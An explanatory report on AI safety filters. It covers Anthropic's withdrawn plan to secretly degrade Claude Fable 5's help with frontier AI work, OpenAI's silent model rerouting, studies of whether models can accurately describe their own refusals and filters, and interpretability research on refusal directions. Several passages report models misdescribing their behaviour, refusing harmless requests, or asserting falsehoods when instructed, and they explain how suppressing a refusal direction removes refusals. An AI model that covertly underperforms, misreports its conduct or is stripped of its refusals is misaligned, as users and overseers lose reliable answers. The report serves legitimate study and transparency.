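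The model's system card, a 319-page document on its tests and safeguards, described a fourth safeguard. It covered requests for help with developing frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Anthropic soon rewrote this passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original on 10 June, and his quotation matches the one in Interconnects. According to the original text, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would not switch to another model. It would make Fable 5 less effective through methods such as these:

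- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model reads, for example by adding an instruction.
- *Steering vectors* are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's activations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of weights instead of all of them.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

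Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that criticism began within hours. Critics argued that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

On 10 June, Anthropic told journalists that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason for the refusal.

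Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The new version (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that triggers a fallback, as in the other areas. The list of changes mentions an earlier version of the safeguard, and a section on the model's welfare still discusses it, but the main description no longer explains how it worked.

Some news reports describe the original safeguard differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, writes that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describes quiet rerouting to a lesser model. The original card ruled out such rerouting, so these reports may have confused the hidden safeguard with the visible fallbacks.

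### Whether anyone could have detected it

Engadget also reports that researchers noticed the behaviour themselves and that the documentation did not disclose it. The quotations from the system card contradict the second claim. Engadget names nobody who detected the safeguard from Fable 5's answers and describes no test. Goldman and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* both trace the outcry to the system card, and the latter places the passage on page 13. The available evidence therefore suggests that the public learned of the safeguard by reading about it.

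Anthropic announced the change a day after the release, so the lack of a published detection doesn't prove that detection was impossible. But the figures in the card suggest it would have been difficult. At a rate of 0.03%, a tester sending typical requests would need about 10,000 for a 95% chance that the safeguard affected at least one. The affected answer would contain no notice, so the tester would still have to recognise it as unusually weak.

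A tester could send only requests about AI development, but would then need to measure a drop in quality. If the safeguard reduced the success rate on such tasks from 70% to 50%, a study would need about 90 tasks with the safeguard and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. For a drop from 70% to 65%, it would need nearly 1,400 of each. The study would also need a version of the model without the safeguard, because a low score alone could mean that Fable 5 was bad at these tasks. However, only vetted partners had access to Mythos 5.

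The low overall rate is a poor measure of the risk to the people affected. If the affected organizations each sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would have triggered the safeguard (0.03% divided by 0.1%). Large AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would lower this share.

A user who receives a weak answer can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the service degraded it. Suppose 80% of degraded answers look weak and 20% of normal ones do, a likelihood ratio of 4. For a user with the average 0.03% risk of receiving a degraded answer, the probability is only about 0.1%. For a researcher with a 30% risk, it is about 63%. Most users could safely ignore the safeguard, but some AI researchers could no longer tell an ordinary weak answer from a deliberately degraded one.

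### OpenAI's rerouting

A case at OpenAI four months earlier shows how much a single field can help. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced automated monitors for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It warned that people who work in security "may be impacted" but did not mention that another model might answer them.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page explained that high-risk traffic would go to GPT-5.2. At the time, only a test version of its command-line tool, Codex CLI, displayed a notice, and OpenAI promised notices in its other software within days. The API's request logs also included the name of the model that answered.

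In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a user reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had suddenly become much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and, on 12 February, found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the model field.

The change in speed was weak evidence on its own. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user had found the new model about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and suspected heavy load, so a slow reply could have come from either model. The slowdown prompted the user on Hacker News to check the field, which identified the model. A Fable 5 user with the same suspicion could not have checked it this way, because the hidden safeguard did not involve a second model.

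The field didn't include the reason for the switch. The user had already verified their identity through OpenAI's access programme, which was supposed to restore GPT-5.3-Codex, but the rerouting still returned. The current request may not have caused it. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a developer's guide, explains that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account. As with sticky routing, the weaker model would then answer requests that no classifier had flagged.

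OpenAI has since added more notices. Its June 2026 help page for GPT-5.6 describes a message saying that a request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. If the check finds no problem, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user sees "This content can’t be shown". The user can retry with a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently.

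A late November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an API error code, `cyber_policy`. It also states that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex, so test results from one may not apply to the other.

| Signal from OpenAI | What it establishes | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| The model field contains GPT-5.2 | Another model answered | This request, or earlier flags on the account |
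| Message about additional checks | An extra check is running | This request, its answer, or recent activity on the account |
| `cyber_policy` error | OpenAI declined to serve the API request | This request, or a temporary loss of access for the user or organization |

The meaning of the `cyber_policy` error depends partly on the customer's contract. Organizations whose data OpenAI does not retain can receive it for a single suspicious request. For other customers, the page mentions the error only in connection with losing access after their activity exceeds thresholds that OpenAI does not publish. A tester who sends a harmless request after losing access would get the same code as for a suspicious one.

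OpenAI may apply some measures without signaling this to the user. In its September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk. The post does not mention notifying those accounts, so two testers could get different refusals without knowing that OpenAI had placed them in different groups.

### The dispute over visible safeguards

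Critics of the hidden safeguard wanted a notice for practical reasons. Researchers can't benchmark a model if they don't know when its provider has weakened it, and customers may pay for worse answers than the model could give. Lambert argues that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned", and says he could not trust Fable 5 in his own field.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic argues for keeping safeguards secret. Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

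The argument is plausible because each notice gives a prober feedback about where the filter's boundary lies. To withstand probing, a filter has to recognise many variations of a forbidden request, and a broader filter also catches more harmless ones. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. Understanding AI reports that on 10 June, one of the filters that were visible from the start responded to the question "What is protein?" by switching to a weaker model, though Fable 5 later answered it normally. The notice let the journalist identify the mistake and later see that it had gone away. If the safeguard had been silent, he might have blamed the model for a poor answer.

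Providers can disclose a filter's decision and still limit what probers learn. A notice that a classifier acted reveals much less than a score, which would show whether each change in wording had moved the request closer to the threshold. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, but this is a weaker deterrent. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused requests of 412 tokens each would cost about $41. Rate limits and account restrictions probably matter more.

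Disclosing that the safeguard existed also made it less useful to hide its decisions. Rival developers knew from the card that Fable 5 might hold back and could use another model, while researchers with legitimate projects had to doubt their results. Complete secrecy would have avoided this, but users could then have learned of the safeguard only through tests that few could run.

Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic should keep others from using the model for frontier development, which is a separate question from whether it notifies users of the restriction. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic's reasons for the restriction. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use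 its best model for frontier research while restricting everyone else, which would increase its power.

Anthropic has kept both the restriction and the notices. By late November 2026, its documentation listed `frontier_llm` as an ordinary refusal category, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar classifier that switches to Opus 5. Anthropic now promises a notice for every fallback in its apps. The Fable 5 launch announcement contained a similar promise, but that promise did not cover the hidden safeguard, which changed the answer without any fallback.

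## What a model can say about its own filters

A user who gets no code or notice may ask the chatbot whether it has a safety filter and what the filter blocks. The chatbot will often give a fluent answer, but the answer is evidence only if the model had some way to know.

### Where the information could come from

A model could draw on public text in its training data, instructions in its context (everything it reads for the current request), earlier turns of the conversation, and its own activations.

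A model's training data may include papers and news reports about filters, but only up to a cutoff date. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.5's cutoff as the end of May 2025, so its training data is unlikely to include *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which appeared in 2026. The model might instead describe an older filter or another company's.

A model's instructions can be more recent than its training data. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model that it "includes additional safety measures for dual-use capabilities", meaning skills that can serve harmless or harmful ends. The model can report from this sentence that safeguards exist, but not how they work.

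A model may also learn from its instructions that a filter has flagged a message. According to Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), the company may send the model a reminder, such as `cyber_warning`, because a user's message "has triggered a classifier". Such a reminder is some evidence of a flag, but it is not conclusive, because Anthropic also sends reminders for other reasons and, according to the same instructions, users can add text that falsely claims to come from Anthropic.

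The application resends the conversation to the model with each new message, but this history may have gaps. With Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic lets developers add an instruction that the service clears at the next user message. Another model may also have written some of the answers. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models can distinguish their own earlier text from inserted text better than chance, though sometimes only from superficial cues such as style. Smaller models make many mistakes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) found that ten open models said they had intended 25.3% of planted replies on average.

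Activations are the only source that is not text. Later layers of a network use what earlier layers computed, so a model could in principle report something about its own internal state.

An external filter sends its score to the service's software rather than to the answering model. Even an activation probe, which reads that model's activations, does its calculation outside the model. The result reaches the model only if the developer puts it into the context, as Anthropic does with its reminders.

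### A model reasons from its own answer

Suppose the bank's customer has received the paragraph about card readers and now asks, "Did your safety filter think my question was harmless?" The model finds its earlier answer in the conversation and replies, "Yes. My answer went through, so the filter judged it harmless." This conclusion needs at least five premises that the model cannot check:

1. A filter was running and checked that exchange.
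2. The filter blocks everything it flags.
3. The history matches what the customer received. An application could keep an answer in its history after an output filter had removed it from the screen.
4. The same model wrote the answer, not a fallback model.
5. A score below the threshold means "harmless". A filter for one kind of harm gives no verdict on others.

At most, the model can conclude, "The conversation I can see contains an answer to your question, but I can't tell whether a filter checked it or what score it got." It could add that if a filter checked the exchange and blocks everything it flags, then it didn't flag this exchange. The customer knows slightly more, having seen the answer arrive, but even that is barely evidence for one kind of safeguard over another.

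The same mistake can occur after a block. If an input filter returned the bank's prewritten refusal and the application stored it as the chatbot's turn, the model may give a reason when asked about a refusal it never wrote. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models justify refusals, counts requests that a filter blocked with an API error (2%) separately from refusals in which the model gave its own reasons.

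### Stated policies and actual refusals

A model should have a better chance of describing its trained refusals, since these are its own behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested such descriptions in GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini.

For each of 45 harm categories, the model answered five questions: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether a request's framing matters, and how it would state its policy in one sentence. DeepSeek-V3.1, acting as a judge, then sorted the answers into four types. An *absolute* rule allows no exceptions. A *conditional* rule names exceptions, such as an educational purpose. An *adaptive* rule also depends on framing, such as fiction. An *opaque* answer is too vague to test.

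In new conversations, the models then received requests from three benchmarks, including 450 harmful requests and 9,000 rewordings of them. Each model answered each request three times, and the majority result counted. Most responses were classified by searching for 48 refusal phrases, and the judge classified the mixed ones. The score is the share of testable requests on which the model did what its rule predicted, averaged over the categories. GPT-4.1, for example, claimed to refuse all requests for threats and intimidation but refused 72 of 207, for a score of 0.35.

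| Model | Absolute rules | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Score, all rules | Score, absolute rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

All four models had the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories (11%). In one clear contradiction, DeepSeek described itself as refusing all religious proselytizing, but wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Such a post may be harmless, but the model's description of its behaviour was wrong.

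All three testable types of rule predict a refusal for every request in the harmful set, so a model that refused all those requests would score perfectly there whichever type of rule it had stated. o4-mini's high score partly reflects how often it refuses. It refused 94% of the original harmful requests and 75% of the rewordings. GPT-4.1's overall score is hard to compare with the others. The published violation counts imply that its 32 adaptive rules were each tested on only about 10 requests, while its absolute rules were each tested on about 200, most of them rewordings. On absolute rules alone, its lead over DeepSeek and Llama is much smaller.

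Mittal names several limits. The study measures the policies models declare, not whatever governs their behaviour internally. The five questions may push models to make stricter commitments than they otherwise would, the results depend partly on a language model as judge, and the benchmarks don't cover every real situation. Mittal describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the four models, although it is one of them. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with it on 156 of the 180 rule types.

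The study tests models' accounts of their trained refusals, not of external filters. The models ran through Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose filter affected the results, but nobody asked them about it. When the filter blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" with an HTTP 400 error before o4-mini could answer, the study counted the block as a refusal by o4-mini. Such blocks raise a model's consistency score even though they don't come from the model.

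Models do better when they predict their response to one specific request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests, each in three wordings. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received that request in a new conversation. Accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model refused only some of the time, accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

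For some models, stated confidence helped show which predictions about their own refusals were correct. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at its highest confidence, and it often predicted refusals that didn't happen. Accurate predictions don't prove that a model consulted its internal state, because a different model or a person could also guess that a chatbot will answer a history question and refuse to give a bomb recipe.

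### Can models detect their own internal states?

To test whether a model has access to its own activations, researchers need to know what those activations contain. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study, did this by inserting a known concept. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average for other words. The resulting set of numbers represents the word's concept. Lindsey added these numbers to the activations at one layer of the network and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

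A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the injected concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. Without the rule about order, a model could write "bread" because of the injection, read its own text and infer that there had been an injection. Lindsey does not count such an inference as introspection. By the same standard, the bank's chatbot was not introspecting when it reasoned from its earlier answer.

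Other researchers ran similar tests on openly available models:

| Study and model | Correct reports with an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1, best settings | About 20% (detected and named) | 0 of 100 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026): Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% detected, 4.6% also named | 0% |
| The same study: Gemma 3 27B before chat training | About 40% detected | 42.3% |
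| Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*: a Qwen model, usual prompt | 0.3% detected | Not comparable with the other rows |
| The same study: Qwen after reading a text on AI introspection | 39.9% detected | 0.6% more than with the usual prompt |

The third row shows why a detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. Before its chat training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports didn't help distinguish the two cases.

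A positive report from Opus 4.1 is fairly strong evidence of an injection. The model reported about 20% of real injections and gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which by the rule of three puts its true false-alarm rate below about 3%. A positive report is therefore at least about 7 times (0.20 / 0.03) as probable with an injection as without one. A denial is weak evidence that there was no injection, because the model denied or missed about 80% of real ones. The Qwen model's usual denials were also misleading, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs in its activations that it had detected the injection.

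The wording of the question also matters. Lindsey's main prompt explained that an injection was possible. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that Opus 4.1 had recognised the injected concept. Asking a chatbot about its filters is closer to the second case.

A model can also notice a change but misdescribe it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model on 821 concepts and found that they often detected that a concept had been injected but guessed the wrong one, commonly "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that largely separate parts of the network handle detecting an injection and naming the concept. When Lindsey planted a word in Opus 4.1's reply and injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model could accept the word as intended and make up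 a reason for it.

### What carries over to an activation probe

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), Ji-An and colleagues tested a setup closer to that of a model with a probe. They chose a direction in the model's activations, much as a probe does, and labelled sentences by how strongly the activations pointed that way. After seeing labelled examples, models could often report the label for a new sentence. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) added a causal check by changing the internal state to see whether the reports changed too. It describes its positive results as preliminary.

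Lindsey objects that the models in the Ji-An study may have learned the labels from the meaning of the sentences rather than from their own activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a stricter study of a related ability, supports this caution. It tested whether four open models could control a state that a probe reads, using a task designed so that the text alone would not reveal the target. It found significant effects in only some settings.

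These results suggest that a model with labelled examples might learn to estimate a probe's score, since it computes the activations the probe uses. But users don't have such labels for a provider's filter, and an estimate of the score wouldn't show the threshold or what the service does after a flag.

The injection experiments apply even less to filters, because they add a pattern to the activations, whereas a probe only reads them. If the service does nothing with the probe's result until the answer is finished, the model computes the same numbers with the probe on or off, so it is equally likely to report a filter either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). Raising the probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would not change the report either. Lindsey requires a genuine introspective report to depend on the state it describes, and a report about the probe's result cannot meet this condition.

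A model might sometimes detect a safeguard that changes its activations. Anthropic's original plan for Claude Fable 5 included steering vectors, which work much like the injected concepts. But a detection rate of 20% under favourable conditions is too low to rely on, and the model might not identify what had changed.

### Following up a self-report

Self-reports can still be useful leads, especially about instructions, which are in the model's input but often hidden from outsiders. Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic's published instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mention a tool for ending conversations. When Willison asked about the tool, the model described detailed rules for it and attributed them to unpublished blocks of instructions that the service adds for particular features.

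Willison concludes, plausibly, that important parts of the instructions remain unpublished. The published instructions for the previous model, Fable 5, mentioned the tool, so Fable 5.1 might have learned about it in training. But the older text called for a single warning, while Fable 5.1 described several attempts to redirect the conversation before a warning. We can't tell from the published text alone whether the extra details come from hidden instructions or other training text, or whether Fable 5.1 made them up.

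A tester can check a lead like this by asking the same question in several new conversations, and also asking about features that don't exist. If the model describes the suspected tool in 9 of 10 conversations and an invented one in 6 of 10, it describes the suspected tool only 1.5 times as often, which is weak evidence that the tool exists. Consistent answers about the suspected tool and denials of the invented ones would be better evidence. The tester can also ask through the provider's API, if it doesn't add the same blocks of instructions as the app. Any details missing from the API answers probably came from the app's instructions, and the rest probably came from training.

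The tester then needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. This could be a refusal code, the provider's documentation, or the results of sending requests that should be blocked if the model's claim about a filter is true. Suppose the bank's chatbot says that a filter blocks all tax questions. The tester can send 20 varied tax questions and 20 similar questions on other subjects, then check the stop reason for each refusal. If the chatbot refuses the tax questions but the stop reasons show that its replies ended normally, it was right about the refusals but wrong about the filter.

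Asking a model the same question again cannot expose a false statement in the operator's instructions, because the model may repeat the statement every time. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow some instructions to assert things it knows are false.

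## Evidence from inside the model

A model's explanation of why it refused a request is unreliable, but anyone who has the model's weights can record and examine its activations. Outside researchers can do this for open models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers publish the weights. For closed models such as Claude, only the developer and people it gives access to can do this.

Activations can help show whether a model represented a request as harmful, whether it was heading toward a refusal before it wrote the first word, and whether changing that representation would have changed the answer. These findings apply to refusals the model learned in training. A filter that runs outside the answering model does not appear in its activations, so they provide only indirect evidence about the filter, by showing what the model would have done without it.

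### Reading a direction and changing it

For each token, every layer of a model computes a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A *direction* in this space is a fixed pattern of change in the numbers, just as "northeast" is a fixed pattern of change in position on a map. To find a direction, researchers usually subtract one average from another, as Lindsey did for injected concepts. For example, they subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones.

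Suppose a layer computed only two numbers, averaging (6, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to a length of 1. To score a new request with activations of (5, 4), a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number in the scaled difference and adds the results: 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless one 2.8, so the new request's score is closer to the harmful average.

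Such a score shows only a correlation. Harmful requests may also differ from harmless ones in length, tone or vocabulary, and a high score could reflect any of these. Even if the score tracks harm, the model may not use that information when it writes its answer.

A direction in a model's activations can correlate closely with its refusals without influencing them. To test whether the direction has a causal role, researchers change the activations along it while the model is running and check whether the answer changes.

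Interventions also have a weakness. Pushing a model's activations strongly along a direction can produce activations that never occur in normal use. In that case, the experiment shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that it does so when a customer sends an ordinary request.

### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they compared activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, which gave them a candidate direction for each layer and position they examined. They used another 32 requests of each kind to pick the candidate that controlled refusals best while changing other behaviour least.

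When researchers suppressed the chosen direction in the models' internal activations, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga and said yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusals.

The procedure selects one direction per model, so it can't rule out others. It also doesn't show what the direction represents, because the models normally refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. A direction that separates the two sets could represent harm, an upcoming refusal, or a mixture of both.

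### Harm without refusal, and refusal without harm

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input. The second comes slightly later because the software adds a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. At each point, they checked whether the mismatched requests resembled harmful requests that the model refuses or harmless ones that it answers.

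| Request | At the end of the request, it resembles | At the end of the input, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful requests | Requests the model answers |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless requests | Requests the model refuses |

At the end of the request, the activations mainly reflected how harmful the request was, and a few tokens later they mainly reflected the coming response. The table shows averages, and the pattern was weaker in some layers of some models.

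Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier point and a refusal direction from the later one. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction did so in up to 100%. This result alone is also consistent with the two directions representing the same thing.

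They therefore designed a task in which the model would use different words to report harm and to refuse. After a request such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now saw the request as dangerous. Adding the refusal direction generally did not change the answer, although it should have if that direction also represented harm.

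The difference is clear on average, but a score for a single request is less reliable. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies a request as harmful if its activations at the end of the request lie closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. This is how often it did so for the mismatched requests:

| Model | Harmful requests the model had answered | Harmless requests the model had refused | Likelihood ratio |
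|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9% | 0% | Very high |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3% | 21.5% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6% | 8.4% | 6.5 |

For Llama 3, a "harmful" result is only 2.8 times as likely for a harmful request as for a harmless one, which is modest evidence. The percentages in the first column may be low because the detector missed representations of harm, or because the model never represented the requests as harmful, which would also explain why it answered them. The labels describe the requests, not what the model represented, so the percentages can't show which explanation is right.

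The experiments support the claim that these three models compute information about harm that can differ from their response and can influence what they write. Zhao and colleagues make a stronger claim when they call the score the model's internal belief about harm.

Harmfulness and refusal scores are still useful for diagnosing a refusal. If a local model refuses the judo question with a low harmfulness score and a high refusal score, its training may have tied refusals to words such as "choke". If both scores are high, the model has probably misclassified the question as harmful.

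### More than one kind of refusal

Models also decline safe requests, such as one that refers to a file the user forgot to attach or one that asks about the model's favourite childhood memory. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same direction accounts for these refusals too. They sorted requests into 11 categories, including hate speech, crime, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 that don't. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

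Researchers compare directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Gemma, the similarity between categories of refusal was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and it was close to 0 for several pairs, so refusals don't all share exactly the same direction. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

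Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. Whichever one the researchers added, Gemma refused 92 to 100 of the 100 requests it should refuse and 93 to 100 of the 100 harmless ones. The style of the refusals varied with the direction. With the direction from questions that treat the model as a person, Gemma stressed that it isn't human. With the direction from incomplete questions, it gave short replies about being confused.

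When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, most of those refusals disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. The remaining refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

To find out what the categories have in common, the researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features that recur across the categories, plus many others tied to a particular subject or style. Each category's direction seems to be a different mixture of these features. Pushing along any one of these directions activates enough of the shared core to cause a refusal.

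This revises the 2024 account without overturning it. A single control can turn off all of a model's refusals without revealing how the model produces them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a similar revision by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusals.

The evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about much larger ones. They also say their interventions test whether the directions are relevant but do not prove that models normally use them to refuse.

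The finding means that a low score on one refusal direction is weak evidence that the model was about to answer. A researcher who computed the direction from requests about weapons and fraud may see a low score just before the model declines a request because a file is missing. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model was about to answer and that a filter produced the refusal.

### Predicting a refusal before the first word

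A model reads the whole request before it writes anything, so a researcher can look for signs of a refusal before there is any output. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect these signs in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Qwen3Guard 4B, which is itself a model for judging whether text is safe. They used 4,982 requests that models should refuse and 5,000 that they should answer. To keep the probes from relying on style, they had another language model rewrite requests of each kind in the style of the other. They also put similar requests in the same set when they split the data for training and testing.

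The best simple probes in the first half of each network classified about 99.3%, 99.2% and 99.5% of requests correctly, which is roughly 7 to 12 mistakes on a test set of about 1,500. Collu and colleagues selected the best layer after seeing the test results, so these figures are slightly inflated, but accuracy was similar in most layers.

The labels, however, came from the datasets and not from what each model did. The probes therefore learned to recognise requests that a model should refuse, not to predict whether a particular model would refuse them. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 1% of an equal number of harmless ones. A probe that reproduces the labels perfectly would predict the model's behaviour correctly 94.5% of the time. But it would be wrong about every harmful request that the model answers and every harmless one that it refuses, the cases where an investigator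 most needs the prediction.

Accuracy may be similar across layers because the subject of a request is available to the model almost as soon as it has processed the words, and a probe could predict the label from the subject. The score at the end of the input in the study by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence of a coming refusal, since it tracked the model's response even when the model refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one.

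### Tracing one refusal step by step

A direction summarises activations at one point in the network, whereas *circuit tracing* follows the computation from the words of a request to a particular word of the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, by Anthropic researchers, describes how to build a *replacement model*, which imitates parts of the real model using features that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to mentions of bombs. The researchers then draw a graph of the features that influenced the word. Where the replacement fails to reproduce the real model, the graph contains an *error node*, which shows that something influenced the word but not what it was.

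Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applies this method to refusals by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The researchers compared two requests for bomb-making instructions, one with "bomb" written normally and one with it spelled out as separate letters. Claude refused both in similar words, but the graphs differed. With the normal spelling, features for "making a bomb" drove the refusal. With the separate letters, features for "bomb" led directly to features for harmful requests, and the word "make" had little influence.

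This difference led to a prediction that anyone could test using only Claude's outputs. If "make" hardly matters when the letters are separate, Claude should also refuse a harmless question that spells "bomb" the same way. Claude normally answers "How do I detect a bomb?" with safety advice. When the researchers asked "How do I detect a B O M B?", it refused, explaining that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives, although they had asked about detecting a bomb.

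The researchers also traced the word "creating" in a refusal of this kind. It seemed to come from the bomb topic combined with a sentence that had already begun as a refusal, so the model completed the sentence with something it would plausibly refuse to do. When they suppressed the features for mentioning bombs, the sentence instead ended with identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups, which Claude also refuses to do. The reason a model gives in a refusal can therefore come from how the sentence began rather than from the request.

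The graph did not show why Claude refused the separate letters, because most of the paths leading back from the features for harmful requests ended in error nodes. Anthropic speculates that Claude had learned in training to refuse disguised requests, but found no direct evidence of this. The internal evidence did suggest an outside test, which confirmed that the refusal did not depend on the purpose of the question.

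### When several explanations fit

A signal that appears with nearly every refusal can still have little to do with causing refusals. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports one such signal in DeepSeek-R1-70B, which is that the model sometimes leaves its reasoning section empty, though it normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. This signal is visible in the text, but the same caution applies to signals that probes find inside the model.

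In a set of 300 responses, half of them refusals, empty reasoning was only weak evidence of a refusal. The reasoning was empty in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. It was therefore also empty in about 64% of the other responses, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.96 / 0.64, or 1.5. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only 3 of them, so empty reasoning had little effect on refusals.

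Collu and colleagues likewise note that their probes' high accuracy shows that information about refusals is present, but not that the model uses it. This matters to someone who uses a probe to explain why a model refused, but not to a developer who deploys one as a filter, since a filter only has to predict.

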